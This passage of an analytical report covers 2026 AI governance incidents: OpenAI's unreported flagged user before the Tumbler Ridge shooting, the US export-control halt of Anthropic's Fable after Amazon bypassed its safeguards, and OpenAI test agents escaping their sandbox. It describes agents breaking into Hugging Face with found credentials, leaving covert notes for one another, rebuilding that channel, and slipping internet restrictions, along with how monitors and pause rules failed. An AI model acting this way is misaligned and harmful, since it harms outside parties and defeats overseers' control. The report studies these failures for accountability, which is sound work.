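What needs correcting depends on the answer. If the people responsible for OpenAI's reputation overruled its investigators, the company gave the decision to the wrong people, much as NASA did when it let managers responsible for the launch schedule waive a safety restriction. If Kwon is right, the company applied its rule as written and the rule was too strict. A written refusal that gave reasons and named the person who made the decision would have quickly settled which account is correct.

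### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the ministers that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it were found today. The company also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on when its automated systems raise a flag.

Some of this work began before the shooting. O'Leary dates the first consultations with experts to "several months" before the letter of 26 February. OpenAI may therefore have had looser criteria by the winter while still holding an account that met them, but nobody has shown that it rechecked its files. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to recheck a year of flagged messages, and said Altman had replied that reassessments were already under way (The Logic). Solomon also asked the Canadian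 AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The Next Web noted that all the changes were voluntary and that OpenAI could reverse them.

### The lawsuits and Canada's response

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California, from families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

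The evidence supports little more than the claim that alerting the police could have prevented the attack. OpenAI argues that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that she was writing far less from November 2025 (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). An FBI complaint alleges that she spent months planning the attack with a man in Washington state on Discord, a messaging service, where OpenAI could not have seen it. Even without knowing about the school, an officer who visited in June could have asked about guns and about whom she was talking to. It is unknown whether an officer would have asked, or whether that would have been enough.

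In September, OpenAI asked to move the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November, it asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss them, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that the company had no duty to warn the police. The judge was due to hear the request to move the cases on 17 December.

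By 5 December, Corley had decided only the narrower question of whether the chat logs should stay sealed. On 3 December, the judge refused OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and ordered their release with limited redactions, such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The logs, due out on 8 December, should let outsiders judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025, but they will not show who at OpenAI said what about it.

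British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would create a new regulator and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and intervene when users discuss suicide or violence. Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator to take another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*. The bill was still before Parliament in September. In October the province's premier at the time, David Eby, was still asking Ottawa for a legal duty to report threats to the police. A lawyer writing as kylaleelawyer thought the province should stop waiting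 and pass its own reporting law, which it could do in a single session.

Geist (2026) had warned against such duties in March, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He argued that chatbot conversations resemble private messages, which an earlier Canadian bill deliberately exempted, and that finding threats in them means monitoring everyone. This is a strong objection to making companies search for threats, but a weaker one to making them report threats their employees have already read, since OpenAI was already monitoring conversations in this case. The remaining worry is that a reporting duty would give companies a reason to monitor less.

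### The therapist's duty to warn

One of the plaintiffs, the husband of a victim, argues that OpenAI owed the same duty as a psychotherapist. That duty comes from a similar California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

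California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist owes this duty to the potential victim, despite also owing the patient confidentiality. California later narrowed the duty by statute, so a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

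Unlike OpenAI's old threshold, the therapist's statutory duty does not require the danger to be imminent, but it does require an identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn about a young offender who threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood and then killed one. A threat against visitors to a mall looks more like that case than like Tarasoff's. So extending the therapist's duty to chatbots unchanged might not have required OpenAI to call anyone.

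OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They have a point, since a therapist examines patients in person and has perhaps a few dozen at a time, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But the courts imposed the duty because the therapist had a special relationship with the patient and knew something the victim did not. The second reason also applies to a company whose employees have read the threats. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that AI firms should have a duty to warn or protect, partly because it would make their liability clearer.

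If the cases move to British Columbia, a Canadian rule may matter more. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed but did not require professionals to break confidentiality when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. European Union law is closer to what Eby wants. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police if it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely, even if the danger is not imminent. But the rule was written for services that store users' content, so it may not cover every chatbot.

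### If an employee had called the police anyway

The reviewers who disagreed with OpenAI's decision could in principle have called the RCMP themselves, but there is no public sign that any of them did. Calling would have meant disclosing a user's private conversations against their employer's wishes, and whistleblower laws are poorly suited to this situation.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late to apply to the original decision. It requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or making them sign away the right to report one. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who reports a monthly update, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal,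 they win unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, US federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate |
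| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers and colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

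A reviewer in the same position today would probably fall outside SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. At Tumbler Ridge, 35 people were killed or injured. The incident must also involve the model in particular ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and a shooting is not one of them. Canadian police are not on the act's list of recipients for reports. The act also does not cover contractors, whom companies often hire to review conversations.

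The general law has a different gap. It protects people who report violations, but no law required OpenAI to report this user, so its failure to do so was probably not a violation. An employee might argue that the user's threats were themselves a crime, but would be relying on a court to agree afterwards. A reporting duty of the kind Eby proposed would help here too, because staff could then report a company's failure to comply as a violation.

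The European directive protects more people and lets them go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But it too depends on a breach of the law, so it gives little protection to an employee who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous.

That leaves company policy. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing staff's shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after the press reported them, and published a policy on raising concerns that October. Companies promise in such policies not to retaliate against people who report suspected violations, but they interpret the promise themselves. The policies also don't authorise a reviewer to send a user's conversations to the police after a manager has refused. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the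 people checking AI companies' safety systems are the same ones who profit from them. OpenAI could partly address this by letting any reviewer appeal a refused referral to a clinician or retired police officer outside the company, who would have the power to decide whether to contact the police.

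## June 2026: the US government has two Anthropic models withdrawn

In 2025, the OpenAI reviewers who wanted to alert the Canadian police could not get their warning outside the company. A year later, Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a new Anthropic model, and their warning reached the US Treasury Secretary. About a day later, the model was unavailable worldwide.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released the other version, Claude Fable 5, to the public with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

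Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a quarrel over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

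### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Most of the times below (US Eastern) come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The exact time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon has found a way past Fable's safeguards |
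| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials |
| Friday morning | Bessent and other senior officials meet at the White House |
| 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, the government gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | That deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |

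Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

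Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Where the two accounts differ

Administration officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to act. One called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's summary of a Politico report. Digital Today says Politico also reported that Amodei took about an hour and a quarter to come to the phone. A source at Anthropic says the company heard nothing about a national security threat until the 1 p.m. call, and then received no details. The accounts conflict only over the morning. The government sent the letter more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, well past its own deadline, and the two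 sides were talking for part of that time.

They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to correct the weakness or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor, and it kept Fable online until the letter came. Officials could reasonably have taken that as a refusal to pause, even if the company was willing to work on a correction.

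Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected. An agency that does not object to a notice has not necessarily approved the release. Neither side has published a document showing whether the government gave its approval.

### Who detected, recommended and decided

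Amazon's researchers found the weakness and, according to Herrera and Nolan, promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a source who says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had a financial reason to keep quiet. If the other companies that called were repeating Amazon's finding, their calls are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

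It is harder to identify who recommended the halt. Jassy reported a weakness, but he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Nobody has shown that he asked for Fable's withdrawal. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before anyone knew of the weakness, so it may have come closest to recommending the halt, though for a different reason.

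In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether the bureau had done the evaluation itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of Commerce and tests AI models. The government has not published an assessment from before the letter, or said who wrote one.

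Lutnick signed the order, but Axios reports that he called Amodei at Trump's direction, so the decision may have been Trump's. Officials from several agencies discussed the matter, but Kessler said there had been no formal interagency review and that the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter of this kind.

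Anthropic could argue its case by telephone but lacked the evidence to argue it well. Its customers and allied governments had no say. In these accounts, Amodei spoke for the company on Friday, and neither its Responsible Scaling Officer nor its Long-Term Benefit Trust is mentioned. Anthropic's policy had prepared it to decide on its own releases but not to respond to a government that wanted one withdrawn that afternoon.

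### What the evidence showed

Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence, though the company did see a demonstration and reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company tested the report's findings on other models. It reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

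Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but some outsiders agreed with it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The comparison with other models matters because a halt does less good if the same harm would happen anyway, which was also true of Anthropic's old promise to pause. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with other models, withdrawing Fable would prevent only a tenth of it, so the chance of an attack would have to be ten times as high to justify the withdrawal.

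However, the government may have been worried about more than the vulnerabilities in the report. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level. If Amazon's method was a sign that people could reach Mythos's full abilities through Fable, tests of weaker models would be little help in judging the danger. Anthropic replies that it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters only within that margin. Nobody had found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Thousands of hours of testing support this, but they can't rule one out.

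A short voluntary pause might have been the best answer to that uncertainty. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to correct the problem or pause access. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought there had been no real bypass but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked. Losing a new model for a weekend would have inconvenienced its users much less than losing it for 18 days. Anthropic refused on the grounds that if minor findings could force a recall, no company could keep a model on sale. That is a good argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against a two-day pause while both sides examined the same report.

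The order is harder to assess because it may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but he did not explain how. That concern fits the suspicion about Chinese access better than it fits Amazon's report. If it was the main reason for the order, Anthropic spent Friday afternoon rebutting evidence that was not central to the decision.

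### Was access to a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called that breadth unprecedented.

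Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim control power before.

American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit this rule fairly well, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But when a user in London sends the model a question, the user receives only an answer, and the weights stay on servers the company controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release of the technology, since the export bureau has classed cloud computing as a service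 outside these rules and wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count.

The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of Claude's answers, so access to the answers may eventually give them much of the technology. The Harvard essay questions this argument because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt finished software, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it. The government could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable. But it would justify blocking only those answers, not all access, unless Anthropic's filters did not work.

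Rozenshtein thought the order's legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear, while the Harvard essay called its legal backing novel and uncertain. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

The export law was also a poor fit for the hazard. The halt covered everyone only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. With such a check, it could have obeyed the letter by cutting off a hospital in Britain while leaving Fable available to a criminal in Ohio. A law written for dangerous AI models would have let Lutnick order what he told Amodei he wanted.

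### Why Executive Order 14,409 supplied no power

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The NSA's director would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

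Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Perez concludes that the order supplied no legal basis for the halt. The order also did not forbid a halt under another law, so Lutnick could use export controls without contradicting its text.

Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, although the order gave companies no duties and the voluntary scheme did not yet exist on 12 June. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Such a statement from an export regulator gives companies good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

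### What Anthropic accepted in principle

Anthropic complied with the letter. In its statement that night, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet that standard.

Amodei had published an essay two days earlier calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the government to have the power to block any model the tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Under this plan, the company could see the tester's findings. On 12 June, the government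 made its decision after a business partner had found the weakness, and Anthropic had to guess which report had persuaded it.

### The return of access

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more.

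On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The letter did not mention Fable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This was reasonable because officials knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

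By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the withdrawn model's safeguards, though they may still have wanted this gap closed.

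Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

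The halt took about a day to arrange and 18 days to reverse. All-clears are normally slow after reactor emergencies too, but Anthropic had no published conditions to meet. On 18 June, when Anthropic had been negotiating for nearly a week, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

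While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant agency had tested and approved the model.

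OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 organisations, a figure from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI proposed the names of organisations and the government responded, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and short-term, and said it should not become the normal way to release models. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after further tests.

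| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Form | Export control order with penalties | Request |
| Basis | Export Control Reform Act | Voluntary agreements |
| First step | Withdrawal from everyone | Release to about 20 organisations |
| Time until general access | 18 days | 13 days |

Perez traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024. OpenAI could have refused the request under these agreements. But it was answering less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline, so the request carried an obvious threat even if nobody stated one. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models were withdrawn, so it might have agreed anyway.

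The OpenAI delay was much less disruptive, mainly because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. It had the same weakness as the Anthropic order. The government published no criteria for approving a customer or clearing the model, and a company left off the list had nowhere to appeal. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, described the result as an "informal" licensing system.

### Fast and secret, or slow and open?

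The government needs a way to act within hours. If a bypass did give the public Mythos's full abilities, attackers could use it while officials were still collecting comments on a proposed rule. Announcing the danger in advance would also encourage more people to look for the bypass. Some of the evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that officials can't show to a company. Even thezvi, who thought this order foolish, wrote that the White House must be able to demand a model's removal and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

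Secrecy achieved little of this on 12 June. Anthropic announced the order and the suspected bypass the same night, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Only the government's reasons and evidence stayed hidden, and Anthropic needed them to correct the problem or show that there wasn't one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

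The government gave no explanation for the order and had published no criteria, and because it had already feuded with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. A White House official insisted that the order had nothing to do with the earlier feud, and that may be true.

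Courts could in theory provide the missing check. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic had the most to gain from a quick ruling, but it negotiated instead because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed Commerce's goodwill to get its models back.

Congress could let the government act quickly and still require it to give reasons. A statute could let a named official halt a model immediately for perhaps five days, provided the official gives the company the evidence within one or two days. To extend the halt, the official would have to persuade an independent reviewer with a security clearance. The FAA's order over El Paso had an end date, but Lutnick's was to last "until further notice". Under a five-day limit, the government would have had to defend its evidence by 17 June, two weeks before Fable came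 back online.

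## OpenAI's test breaches, training pauses and outside assessors, May to November 2026

In June 2026, some of OpenAI's models were misusing the computers on which the company trained and tested them. The models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of their closed test environment through flaws in a service inside it. They used login details they had found online to break into Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the problems.

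The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and could read 956 secrets stored there. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

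### Warnings before the break-in

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times article that DT Next republished. The newspaper saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, say the company added no new safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

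The employees were right about the monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the system it had adopted by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it already knew about the incident (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

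Staff also saw signs of the problem itself. From 12 May, agents meant to work separately had been leaving notes for one another in a shared service for downloading software. OpenAI listed the warnings in a technical report in August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed this, but security leaders did not learn of the board |
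| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Someone or something was using internal credentials in an unusual way | OpenAI began stopping the hacking test, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

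Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found engineers saw the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The May warning therefore failed much as the warnings did on the first day at Three Mile Island, when nobody knew what the readings meant.

That explanation is weaker for 27 June. By then the on-call staff knew that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route through the network, and they let the test run anyway. Their reason was understandable, since OpenAI had designed the test to make agents hack things and signs of hacking could look like signs that the test was working.

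Even so, stopping the test would have been cheap. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. Suppose that stopping the test for a few days would have cost $100,000 and prevented the break-in. Using the lower estimate and leaving out the harm to Hugging Face, a halt was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 2.5%.

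The restart on 7 July was a separate mistake. The leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reported. Rebuilding the service wiped the board, but by 8 July agents had created a new one and reached the internet again. If the leaders had consulted the on-call staff before the restart, they might have learned that they needed to deal with the agents as well as the software the agents had exploited.

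OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post on the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording is closer to admitting a mistake, but neither document identifies who received each signal or who approved the restart.

People outside the company also had trouble getting their warnings taken seriously. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly.

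### Ten days to shut down one family of models

OpenAI still needed time to stop everything involved after it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

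Carrying out a halt was therefore an obstacle separate from deciding on one. An AI company may have many versions of a model running in different experiments, which can make them harder to locate than a reactor. OpenAI is building tools that let staff find and stop tests by the type of agent, task or work involved.

The company also promised to "clarify decision rights", which covers who may pause an activity, isolate a system, arrange to notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. These are the right powers to assign, but OpenAI published the promise without naming the people or posts that would hold them.

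### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety.

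The company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might be able to carry out the most dangerous cyberattacks. But in a briefing, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". No published rule required a pause after a model had broken into another company, but the Astra evidence did match a trigger that OpenAI had published in advance, the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework.

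OpenAI did not disclose who decided on the pause. It told the government about one part of the slowdown, the planned delay of Astra, before announcing it. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

During the slowdown, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI also began requiring staff to pause an activity after a severe alert, meaning one about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It allows up to another 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, so an hour can pass before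 the activity is paused.

Suppose that five of every 100 severe alerts are real, and that staff can clear 60 of the 95 false ones in half an hour. Under OpenAI's rule, they then pause the other 40 activities, 35 of them needlessly. Suppose also that if activities could continue until someone proved them dangerous, staff could prove it in time for only two of the five real cases. OpenAI's rule would then cause 38 more pauses and catch three more real dangers. That would be worthwhile if missing a real danger does more harm than about 13 pauses, which seems very likely when the danger is a break-in at another company.

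The August rule might have changed the outcome of the 27 June alert. The on-call staff had confirmed that the alert was true, because agents were moving through the network, but they judged that the test could continue. Under the rule, the only question is whether the alert is false. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a reviewer who thinks hacking is normal in a hacking test might rate the same activity as less severe.

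Two half-hour periods are also long compared with how quickly the July agents acted. On 11 July they obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading a file, and shared them with other agents 26 minutes later. A pause an hour after the upload would have been too late to prevent the theft. The rule can stop such agents only if monitoring detects their earlier steps, which OpenAI thinks it would have done in July. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also has limits, because models do not always write down their real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide them.

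The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI requires it during reinforcement learning and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. This is close to what the two employees had asked executives for.

### September: the alarm works and the stop does not

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from a research task it was struggling with. OpenAI had thought the run was safe partly because it assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

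TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said this failure caused confusion over whether anyone should stop the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times as long as the rule allows for a severe alert.

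The agent did little harm in that time, but the episode exposed a weakness in combining automatic and human control. When software fails to stop a run as it should, a reviewer may assume that it is about to, or that it has classified the activity as acceptable. OpenAI could avoid this by telling reviewers to stop the run themselves whenever the automatic stop has not worked within, say, two minutes, since stopping a run twice does no harm.

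Later that month, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on running more tests in which people try to break the system's defences. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

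This halt was broader than the one in August, although the incident behind it was much less harmful. That makes sense because a harmless escape can reveal the same gap as a harmful one. The conditions for resuming were clearer than those in the US government's order against Anthropic, but OpenAI again judged for itself whether it had met them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing names

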